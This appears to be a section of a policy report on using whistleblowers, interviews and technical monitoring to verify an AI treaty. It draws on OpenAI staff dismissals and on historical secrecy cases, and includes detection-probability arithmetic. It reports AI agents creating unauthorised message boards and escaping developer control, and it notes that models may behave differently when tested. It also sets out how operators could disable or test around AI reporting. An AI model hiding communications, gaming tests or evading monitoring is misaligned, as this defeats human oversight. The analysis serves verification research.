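The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's denial is weak evidence because, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had punished people for speaking up would also deny it. But OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open dissent. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes a public post from 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. Wang and 1,385 other people had signed a petition to slow down AI development, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, which collects reactions to the case. Public criticism alone therefore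 can't explain why OpenAI chose these three.

OpenAI also has reason to worry about spies. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Such fear would directly weaken verification. METR learned from OpenAI staff that the models' unauthorised message boards went back to May, and a researcher who expects a phone inspection may not share that kind of information.

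Someone outside OpenAI could read the evidence in confidence and say whether it supports the dismissals, without revealing any secrets. But regulators have had trouble getting information from the company about other matters. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about security incidents with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. It also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. No court has yet assessed these claims.

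### Reporting or leaking?

The dismissals raise the question of when an employee may give confidential information to an outside safety body, and current law handles it badly. Since 2016 American law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. METR and Redwood Research are neither, and they are not among the recipients named in the whistleblower laws of the states where most American AI companies work. An engineer who sends them a secret model design without permission has therefore probably broken her contract, even if her worries are justified.

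The same question came up at OpenAI two years earlier. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and a colleague. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also written a memo about weak security at OpenAI, and believed that this had contributed to his dismissal. thezvi summarises this account in *OpenAI #8* but warns that it is only one side of the story.

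There are good arguments for strictly requiring employees to get permission before they share confidential information with outsiders. A company can't keep secrets if each of several thousand employees may decide which outsiders to tell. A spy could claim to have been consulting a safety group, and a genuine safety group may have weaker computer security than the company. But the rule also lets the company decide what its evaluators learn about it. If METR receives an incomplete set of logs, an employee who knows this needs permission from the people who selected the logs before telling METR.

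It would be better for the law to treat reporting a problem separately from disclosing the secrets behind it. An employee who tells an appointed evaluator "there are earlier logs you haven't seen" or "the new model writes down less of its reasoning" reveals very little that a competitor could use. The law could protect such statements whenever the evaluator has an official role and a duty of confidentiality, and the employee reasonably believes the statements are relevant. Designs, code and model weights could stay on the company's secure equipment, as Baker and colleagues propose for interviews. Sending a design to a researcher with no official role would still be a breach.

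Anthropic has moved part of the way towards such a rule. According to Hindustan Times, it agreed in October to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. One exception is model architecture, a model's internal design, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This gives employees much more certainty than Korbak says he had. But the exception covers what worried the three OpenAI researchers most, that new architectures would make models harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee with the same fear would still need someone other than METR to report it to.

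### When the secret belongs to a state

A company can dismiss and sue people who report on it. A state can also imprison them and classify the information they want to report. The best-known case in nuclear disarmament is Mordechai Vanunu, who worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. He secretly took about sixty photographs there, including some of a hidden underground plant for separating plutonium, and gave them to London's Sunday Times in 1986. Nuclear experts who examined his evidence for the newspaper concluded that Israel might have enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

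An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist befriended Vanunu in London and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea. The Sunday Times published his account on 5 October. The Israeli government didn't confirm until 9 November that it was holding him, and it didn't say how it had caught him. In late December he wrote on his palm that he had been hijacked in Rome, and held his hand against the window of a police van for photographers to see.

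An Israeli court convicted Mordechai Vanunu of treason and espionage in a closed trial and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country and from speaking to foreigners without permission, and courts have jailed him again for breaking these conditions.

Vanunu had no channel to report through. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he hadn't exposed a treaty violation, and IAEA inspectors had no right to visit the plant in his photographs. Most governments that followed the issue believed him, but no inspection took place. From Israel's point of view, he had broken an oath of secrecy and endangered the country. An AI treaty would have to require its members not to make that argument against people who report to the verifier, and a member that was cheating would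 be the most tempted to make it anyway.

The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov came closer to reporting a treaty violation. In September 1992, a few months before Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, he published an article revealing that his institute had developed a new class of nerve agents. The authorities arrested him the following month and tried him for disclosing state secrets, but dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. Publicity probably protected him, in a country that was then unusually open, but it did less to get his warning acted on. The convention's members didn't add these agents, known as Novichok, to its lists of controlled chemicals until 2019, the year after somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury.

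Surveillance lets a state find a source without waiting for a confession. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team has built a version of ChatGPT that compares published news stories with internal messages, email and documents to identify who had seen the leaked information. A government could do the same with phone locations, travel records and payments for an entire workforce. The verifier can make this harder by never quoting a report and removing any detail that only a few people knew.

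States can also put pressure on people through their relatives. Human rights organisations have documented many cases in which Chinese police questioned or threatened the families of critics who had moved abroad. If an engineer gets asylum in another country, her government may still be able to threaten her parents, so an offer of residence that covers only her partner and children does not fully protect her from pressure.

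### Reports that are wrong

A false report can do as much harm as a suppressed one, and most false reports are probably honest mistakes. Suppose an electrician reports that a building with 5,000 AI chips is missing from the register, but the operator registered it under the street's old name. The electrician is wrong only about the register. The verifier can correct the error with a map and should still thank him for the report.

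A grudge is a poor reason to dismiss a report. At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample had one, and their reports were well-founded enough to put them on lists of notable whistleblowers. Someone whose employer has treated her badly may exaggerate, but she also has less loyalty holding her back from reporting. The hope of a reward can also tempt people to lie, but it can persuade a hesitant accomplice to come forward. The verifier should record these motives and then check the claims.

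Planted information is more dangerous because somebody has designed it to survive the obvious checks. In early 2003 the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its experts identified them as forgeries using little more than ordinary internet searches. One letter from 2000 bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. American and British officials had treated the supposed purchase as serious evidence for months. These forgeries were careless, but a forger with AI tools could now produce thousands of consistent chip invoices, job logs and emails.

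A company might plant a report to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre. A cheating state might plant several about buildings of its own where it has nothing to hide. If inspectors make three short-notice visits and find a furniture warehouse, a cold store and a university computer room, the state will have a good excuse to resist a fourth visit.

### How Curveball's story survived

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called "Curveball", arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped build mobile laboratories where Iraq made biological weapons. The Germans questioned him until September 2001 and passed their notes to American military intelligence, which distributed nearly a hundred reports based on them. In October 2002 American agencies, relying almost entirely on his account, told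 Congress with high confidence that Iraq had such laboratories. Colin Powell presented al-Janabi's story to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. In 2011 al-Janabi told The Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

He passed several checks. He was an engineer and had worked at the site he described, so his technical details made sense to specialists. His story also fitted what the agencies already believed, since Iraq had lied about biological weapons until 1995 and might well have put its laboratories on trucks to avoid inspection. Other sources seemed to confirm it, but American military intelligence had already judged one of them, a defector, to be a fabricator in May 2002, and nobody had withdrawn his report. The hundred reports all came from one man but looked like a large body of evidence.

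The Germans did not let American agencies question him, and said that he disliked Americans. Only one American official met him before the war. The people who relied on him most therefore couldn't ask him follow-up questions, while the Germans who knew him increasingly doubted his reliability.

Al-Janabi's account could be checked against the building he described. He said that trucks entered a warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, through a door at one end and left through a door at the other. Satellite images showed a wall across that route. American analysts noticed the wall but suggested that it might be temporary or a deception. UN inspectors visited the site on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech, and found that the wall was real and that trucks couldn't have used the building as al-Janabi had described. The invasion went ahead the following month.

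Investigators later found that employment and travel records also contradicted al-Janabi's account. He had lost his job in 1995 and was abroad at the time of a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed in 1998. Western agencies could hardly have used these records before the war, because most were only in Iraq, but the agencies could have waited for inspectors to examine the wall.

An AI verifier should therefore pick out details that would be hard to explain away if they were wrong, and decide before checking them what result would count against the source. If an engineer says that trucks brought transformers to the north gate in March, the lack of a north gate should count against the engineer. If analysts would explain away a missing gate, checking for it doesn't test the report. The verifier should also count sources rather than documents, and should either question the source directly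 or give the report little weight.

### A true report among thousands

Beri and Baker argue that false reports matter less for their number than for how often they succeed. They draw on work by the economist Yehonatan Givati. Suppose a cheat faces punishment with probability q, and an honest party faces the same punishment with probability r because of a false report. Cheating then adds only q − r to the risk, so a fine F deters a violation worth G only if

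(q − r) × F > G

With q at 40% and r at 5%, a fine of $10 billion deters violations worth up to $3.5 billion, compared with $4 billion if r were zero. This loss of deterrence is modest, and a verifier that almost never acts on a false report avoids nearly all of it.

This argument assumes the verifier has time to examine every report. According to Beri and Baker, critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. With almost 25,000 tips a year, 40 people would each handle about 625, or two to three every working day. Even without the 14,000 tips that came from two individuals, each person would handle more than one a day, and a report about a forbidden training run could easily take a week to examine.

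Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 reports a year, of which one is true, and can properly investigate 100. A quick first reading passes 80% of true reports and 10% of false ones. About 100 false reports pass, so the verifier can investigate nearly every report that passes, and the true report has a 79% chance of being investigated. If a hostile state sends another 9,000 plausible false reports, about 1,000 pass the first reading. The verifier can still investigate only 100, so the true report's chance falls to 8%, even if investigators recognize every false report they investigate as false.

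An attacker with a language model can add false reports faster than a verifier can hire staff to review them. Hiring would help, but making reports harder to send would be more effective. The verifier could require a personal visit or a lawyer's signature, or ask for a detail that an outsider couldn't guess. These requirements would also turn away a frightened engineer who can manage only a short anonymous message. The verifier could keep a separate queue for such messages and examine a random sample, which would at least give each one a known chance of being read.

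### What corroboration costs

To avoid another case like Curveball, a verifier could require independent support for every report before acting on it. Suppose that one in fifty reports that reach an investigator is true, and that the investigator finds support for 60% of true reports and 2% of false ones. A supported report is then true with a probability of about 38%, compared with 2% for reports overall, but the verifier drops 40% of the true reports.

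A rule that requires reports from two insiders would lose many detections. If hidden sites produce an average of half a report each, and insiders decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 39% and the chance of two or more is only 9%, so the rule would discard about three-quarters of detections. In a compartmentalised project it might discard all of them, because there may be only one person who both understands the violation and is willing to report it. Supporting a single report with an electricity bill or a satellite image doesn't require a second frightened insider to come forward.

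The inspected party must also have no control over the corroboration. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's description of the terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is better than silence, but the rule works worst for information that only employees have, where their testimony would be most valuable.

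The standard of proof should depend on what the verifier is about to do. A single anonymous message is enough to justify looking at an existing satellite image, because a mistake wastes only an hour of an analyst's time. A challenge inspection needs at least one detail that somebody has checked, and a public accusation needs much more.

Checking a report also takes time, and the source may be in danger meanwhile. The Sunday Times questioned Vanunu in London for nearly three weeks and showed his evidence to experts, much as a careful verifier would. He disappeared five days before the paper published his story. A verifier should get a source like him to safety before it starts checking the report.

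## What the silence of a workforce shows

In most years a whistleblower channel will produce no true reports, either because nobody has broken the rule or because nobody has spoken. The verifier has to decide how far this silence should reassure it. Many people would find it very reassuring, because a secret shared by hundreds of people seems so hard to keep. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

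1. A large secret AI project needs many people.
2. Many of them would recognise that it breaks the rule.
3. Each of those people has some chance of reporting it.
4. These chances are largely independent of one another.
5. The verifier would believe a report.

Baker and colleagues base all three of their personnel layers on a version of this argument, which is that large groups struggle to collude without someone disclosing or leaking the secret. If all five premises hold, silence is strong evidence of compliance.

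### The arithmetic

Let n be the number of people who would recognise the violation, and let q be the chance that any one of them makes a report within a year that the verifier believes. If they decide independently, all n stay silent with probability (1 − q)^n, just as n random checks can all miss a false entry. Therefore

detection probability = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If n is 300, as at the hidden data centre, and q is 1%, the detection probability is 95%. It drops to 26% if q is only 0.1%, or if q stays at 1% but the workforce is cut to 30. The two changes have the same effect because, when q is small, the result depends almost entirely on n × q, the expected number of reports.

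Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the state has a hidden site, which is odds of 1 to 9. If nobody makes false reports, an honest state always produces silence, so the update is simple:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − q)^n

With 300 people and a q of 1%, a year of silence cuts the probability of a hidden site from 10% to just over half a percent. In the other two cases it falls only to 7.6%, so the verifier learns very little.

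| Assumptions | Detection probability | Probability of a hidden site after a year of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 people, q = 1% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 300 people, q = 0.1% | 26% | 7.6% |
| 30 people, q = 1% | 26% | 7.6% |
| 55 people, q = 1% | 42% | 6.0% |
| 300 people, q = 1%, even chance that the channel is blocked | 48% | 5.5% |

### Who would recognise the violation

The row with 55 people probably describes the hidden site better than the row with 300. It counts only the 40 AI researchers and the 15 managers and officials, because the other 245 people may not know that the site breaks an agreement.

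A verifier could raise n by making the violation easier to recognise. If it published the addresses of all declared data centres, the 90 operators at the hidden site could see that theirs was missing. With 145 people able to recognise the violation, the detection probability would be 77%. States might object, but the list would reveal nothing about how to build a model.

People who never join the project can also expose it. Scher expects that making the research illegal would leave far fewer people willing to do it. He guesses informally that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. A secret project would then have to approach people who might refuse, and each person who refused would be a witness outside the project. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project. Researchers who had heard of these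 stings might report a real approach, if only to protect themselves.

But the same law would also filter the staff. Anyone who accepts a job on an illegal project has shown that they can live with it, or that they are more afraid of their government than of the law. A project staffed by such people would have a much lower q than an ordinary AI company.

### When everybody is silent for the same reason

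Independence is the weakest of the five premises. The 300 people have the same employer, security officers and government. If the state has bugged the verifier's building or threatened everyone's family, it has silenced them all at once.

Suppose there is an even chance that the channel is completely blocked, and that otherwise q is 1%. The detection probability is then half of 95%, or just under 48%, and silence leaves the probability of a hidden site at 5.5%. Even if 30,000 people worked at the site, the detection probability could not rise above 50%.

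A verifier who works with averages can easily miss this problem. Suppose the channel is equally likely to work, in which case q is 2%, or to be blocked, in which case q is zero. The average q is 1%, for which the formula gives 95%, but the true figure is 50%.

If the verifier's analysts have decided that a state would never cheat, or don't understand the technology, they may also dismiss every report, however many they receive, as happened with Harry Markopolos's repeated warnings to the SEC about Bernard Madoff.

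Silence from one year to the next isn't independent either. The second year of silence should count for much less than the first, unless new people have joined, because somebody who has known about a project for a year and said nothing has probably decided to stay silent. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year. Treating the years as independent would reduce the 10% suspicion to about 0.03% after two years without a report, which is too low.

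Dependence can occasionally help the verifier. If one engineer reports, colleagues who didn't want to report alone may follow. But dependence doesn't make the first report more likely.

The verifier can learn more by testing whether the channel is open than by estimating the size of the workforce. An open channel should bring in a steady flow of minor reports about miscounted chips, late forms and unpleasant managers. If such reports persuaded the verifier that the chance of a blocked channel was 10% rather than 50%, silence about hidden sites would lower its suspicion to 1.6%. But the minor reports come mostly from declared sites, so they don't show that anyone at an undeclared site could reach the channel.

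### Looking for q

Nobody has measured q for a secret AI project. It depends on how "defectible" the project is, to use the philosopher Charles Pigden's term. A conspiracy is defectible if leaving it does people little harm and brings them high rewards. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) argues that if a supposed conspiracy is highly defectible and yet nobody defects, there is reason to doubt that it exists. A project whose staff face prison for talking is barely defectible, so their silence is only weak evidence that there is no project. Offering rewards and asylum therefore helps a verifier both by bringing in reports and by making the absence of reports more informative.

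Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on secret-keeping. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would require too many people to stay silent for too long. In his model, each of N conspirators has a probability p per year of exposing the secret, on purpose or by accident. The probability that the secret has come out after t years is

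L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. It has the same formula as the detection probability.

To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American public health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic testing at the FBI.

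| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensic testing | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about 4 in a million, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, he calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 workers would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years.

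At the same rate, though, silence from the staff of a hidden data centre would show very little. With 300 people, the chance of exposure is 0.12% in the first year, and it would take about 2,400 years to reach 95%. The rate from the FBI case is sixty times higher but still gives only about a 7% chance in a year, so a year of silence would reduce a 10% suspicion that the data centre exists to 9.4%. By Grimes's figures, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure, and a secret AI project could involve far fewer people.

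Grimes's numbers are unreliable and could be wrong in either direction. He counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, although most of them probably didn't, and this makes each person look much better at keeping secrets. But all three secrets in his sample came out, and secrets that haven't come out can't enter such a sample, so his estimate of the leak rate could be too high. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his cautious assumptions outweigh the selection bias.

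A critic in Little Atoms pointed out that Grimes's formula goes wrong when the number of conspirators changes. If 5,000 conspirators dwindle to 2,500 over ten years, it gives the same result as for a group that always had 2,500. The calculated probability that the secret has already come out can then fall as conspirators die, which is impossible. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), avoids this by adding up the risk over time. The critic conceded that the error made little difference to the original conclusions, but thought the remaining assumptions improbable. One reader, in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), called Grimes's input values "completely unsupportable".

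In *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, Hagen (2022) examined the sources, including Grimes, that academics cite for the claim that conspiracies usually fail, and found their arguments unconvincing. The main problem is that nobody can count the conspiracies that succeeded.

The formula has another oddity. The term in square brackets is a probability, so it can never exceed one, and in Grimes's model even a million careless conspirators have a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year. This hardly affects the result for 300 people with low leak rates.

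### What corporate fraud adds

Research on corporate fraud comes closer to counting the secrets that stay hidden. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, the manuscript of their 2010 paper on fraud and rewards, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) also traced who first brought each of the 216 cases to light. They read about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the exposure, which was often not the person the press had called the whistleblower. Employees started it in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator.

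These are shares of the frauds that came out. To estimate how many never did, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies were its clients in 2001, when the Enron scandal ruined its reputation. They had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors began looking for the next Enron among them. The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all the fraud they had already begun. Then

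share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposure at other companies ÷ rate of exposure at former Andersen clients

The best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If the scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's former clients, the true share is lower. They also estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court.

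If a third of frauds come out and employees expose 17% of those, then very roughly, employees expose about 6% of all frauds. If 50 employees know about a typical fraud, a number chosen purely for illustration, q would be about 0.1% over the fraud's whole life, which is the pessimistic case in the table.

Corporate fraud is still a poor model for a secret AI project. A company that falsifies its accounts has to publish them, so auditors and investors who have never met an insider can notice that something is wrong, whereas the operators of a hidden data centre publish nothing. The American government also wanted to hear about these frauds and sometimes paid for the information, but a state that runs a secret project will try to imprison whoever reports it. Even under those better conditions, 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly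 different duties.

But an AI researcher might be more willing to speak than an accountant. A misstated profit harms investors, while a researcher may believe that a forbidden model could kill people, perhaps including her own family. The estimates from fraud leave this motive out. q could therefore be well above 0.1% for an AI company hiding a project from its own government, though it could easily be below 0.1% for a project run by a government.

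A treaty verifier could use the Andersen method to measure how well its own whistleblower channel works. It would choose some declared companies at random, inspect them far more closely than usual, and compare the violations it found there with those that insiders had reported elsewhere. This would show how many violations insiders leave unreported at declared companies, but not at undeclared sites.

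### Two very large secrets

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence against the idea that large secrets come out quickly. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and came into force in 1975. It then expanded its work on them, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but many knew only a cover story about vaccines or defence, and few could travel abroad.

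Western governments had reason to be suspicious. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments gained firm knowledge only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

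If the programme employed 30,000 people on average, they worked about 420,000 person-years between the convention's start and Pasechnik's defection. One decisive report in that time is a rate of roughly 2.4 per million people per year, close to Grimes's lowest figure. A single defection can't establish a rate, and both calculations count many people who knew nothing, but it is sobering that two such different methods give results of the same order of magnitude.

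The convention had no inspectorate, no interviews and no channel for insiders. A verifier that offered safe meetings and asylum might have heard from an insider years earlier. But the Soviet government would have known about the meetings and could have kept people with important knowledge from attending. Pasechnik had both the knowledge and permission to travel, and a careful state can ensure that very few people have both.

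The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most of them didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the public learned of the bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945. Even Joseph Rotblat, who left the project for reasons of conscience, kept it secret.

But the secret had already reached the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, had each approached Soviet intelligence and supplied details of the bomb's design. Fuchs did not confess until 1950, so for years the American government did not know how much had leaked.

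The project therefore looked silent to the public long after insiders had talked to a foreign power. An insider at a secret AI project might likewise go to a rival's intelligence service, out of conviction or for money, and the verifier's channel would stay empty. An empty channel is much stronger evidence that nobody has reported to the verifier than that nobody has talked at all.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission and that leading physicists in the field no longer seemed to be publishing. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A verifier could similarly look for AI researchers who stop appearing at conferences. Their absence would be harder to notice than the physicists' was, because researchers at AI companies already keep much of their work unpublished.

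### How many people a model needs

Both programmes needed factories and large workforces. AI development has needed far fewer people, and the number may fall. The table applies the detection formula, with q set to 0.1%, to Baker and colleagues' contributor counts for three models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | All named contributors | Detection probability | Core contributors | Detection probability |
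|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 25% | 85 | 8% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 41% | 222 | 20% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | 71% | 712 | 51% |

The lists leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. The figure for GPT-4 also excludes staff at Microsoft, which helped to design the infrastructure. But none of these companies was trying to keep its team small. A state trying to hide a project would start from the core contributors and ask which of them it could do without.

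These counts are already out of date, because AI systems are taking over parts of the work. Scher wrote in 2026 that the leading companies are trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, although people remain important. He expects this to change substantially within several years, and thinks that by the time a treaty takes effect, AI systems will probably do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Until then, a secret project needs both experts and chips, but afterwards, he writes, "only compute is needed".

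This is a forecast, but even a small reduction in staff would matter. Automation would first remove the researchers, the people most likely to recognise a violation. If the hidden site needed five researchers instead of 40, only 20 people there would necessarily understand what it was for. With q at 1%, the detection probability would fall from 42% to 18%, even though 265 people still worked at the site.

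Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain in any case, including leaders, data centre staff and those who oversee the AI systems. How many remain depends partly on how far a shortage of computing power would hold back automated AI research, and researchers disagree about this. If the shortage is a severe limit, a secret project would need a bigger data centre, with more builders, electricians and suppliers. If it isn't, a few people and a modest number of chips might be enough, and silence would be almost no evidence against a secret project.

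Automation therefore strengthens the case for rules that an electrician can apply, such as a ban on unregistered clusters.

### AI systems as witnesses

Baker and colleagues suggest that if AI systems replace the researchers, they could perhaps also replace the whistleblowers. Systems trained to report violations would have access to better evidence than most human employees, because they would write the code and run the experiments.

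One advantage of such reporting over human reporting is that a verifier could measure its reliability. It could stage a thousand fake violations and count how many the system reports, which nobody can do with a thousand engineers. But Scher notes that AI models are increasingly able to tell when somebody is testing them, so a system might report reliably in drills and behave differently at work.

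The number of AI systems at a site is a poor guide to the chance of a report, because copies of one model are not independent witnesses. If the developer removes the reporting behaviour from the model before copying it, every copy stays silent. Compartmentalisation also becomes very easy. The operator can give each copy a narrow task, describe it as work on weather forecasts, and erase the copy's memory afterwards. It can even test thousands of descriptions in private until it finds one that the system doesn't report, whereas a state usually gets one attempt to mislead a human engineer.

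Several groups of people could disable the reporting:

- The developer's training staff could retrain the model or leave the behaviour out.
- The site's operators could block its messages, since they control every connection to the outside.
- The project's leaders could use an older or stolen model that never had the behaviour.

Anyone who did any of this could report it, but if two engineers were enough to do it, the probability of detection would be only about 2% with q at 1%.

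People could also manipulate the reports. A company might show inspectors a model that reports violations while using another copy for the forbidden work. A rival might plant documents that lead an honest system to accuse its owner falsely. Even without sabotage, if automated engineers carried out a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, the verifier would receive ten false reports a day.

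Some of these problems have partial solutions at declared data centres. The verifier could approve a particular model, check that the chips run only that model, and require a digital signature on its reports. Scher discusses restricting chips to approved models, but warns that the closest precedent, software locks meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. The verifier could also read the AI systems' records of their work, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human staff.

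None of this applies to a hidden site, where the state chooses the model and no inspector checks what it runs. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI agents can act in ways their developer did not intend, so a state couldn't be certain that its systems wouldn't report the site. The verifier can't assign a probability to that risk, which falls on the state. AI reporting could make false declarations riskier at known data centres, but the verifier shouldn't treat a lack of AI reports as evidence that no undeclared ones exist.

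## Combining human sources with technical monitoring

One person who names an address can help a verifier a lot, because inspectors and satellites can then examine a single building instead of a whole country. Instruments can also test what people say. If a workforce is small and afraid to speak, the absence of reports is only weak evidence of compliance. How much is gained by combining human sources with technical monitoring depends on the kind of violation, and on whether the precautions that hide it from instruments also keep people from reporting it.

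### Who would know about each violation

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three kinds of violation. The table adds the human source and the instruments that seem best suited to each kind.

| Violation | Who would know | Best human source | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work isn't what the state claims | Researchers and engineers on the job, people who fake the evidence, officials who gave the order | Interviews, since many of these people are on the staff list | Partial re-runs of the work |
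| Undeclared work on known chips | The same groups, people whose permitted work the state altered as cover, managers of the cluster | Interviews, and employees' checks of the declaration | Power sensors, network taps |
| A hidden data centre | The same groups (except the cluster's managers), builders, guards, maintenance staff, suppliers of chips and energy, designers, buyers, lawyers | Whistleblower channels, and interviews at suppliers | Chip tracking, satellite images |

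Re-running part of the declared work may not expose a false claim if the developer has cleverly forged results it never computed. The engineers who wrote the forgery would then know about a deception that the technical monitoring had missed.

Undeclared work on known chips has to take chip-hours from something else. Baker and colleagues describe three signs that sensors might detect: declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and an unexpected pattern in the power readings. None of these signs is precise. If a log shows that a job took 23 days, a verifier can't easily tell whether the code was inefficient or the state used three of those days for something forbidden. An engineer who remembers that the job normally takes 20 days can say which runs to examine.

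A hidden data centre has the widest range of potential witnesses and is monitored by the fewest instruments. Trying to hide it can add more witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre before, and that company's staff could talk. A more ordinary hiding place, such as an underground hall, would also need builders who could become witnesses.

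### Natanz: from a press conference to a swab

The exposure of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows how a claim by outsiders can lead inspectors to physical evidence. At a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, accused Iran of secretly developing nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). Its spokesman located a secret site near Natanz, named two construction firms working there and gave the street address of a front company, Kala-Electric (Jafarzadeh, 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). He also said that the project's secrecy had caused a dispute with the local governor's office, and that a deputy governor of the province had come to visit and been turned away.

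It is still unclear where the group got its information. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group cited sources inside the Iranian government. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* says it is widely believed that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that American intelligence already knew about the site and that somebody leaked the information to the group. He cites a December 2002 trade journal report that the IAEA had received the site's coordinates about six months earlier and had checked them against commercial satellite photographs. Lewis's account rests largely on unnamed officials, who had an interest in seeming well informed. But the group wrongly described Natanz as a plant for producing nuclear fuel, an important error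 that fits his view that its information was second-hand.

Natanz is therefore weak evidence for whistleblowing, but better evidence that a public claim can be useful even when a verifier already has secret information. In September 2002 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran about the sites "as reported in the media", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Because the claim was public, he could ask without revealing what any government had told him.

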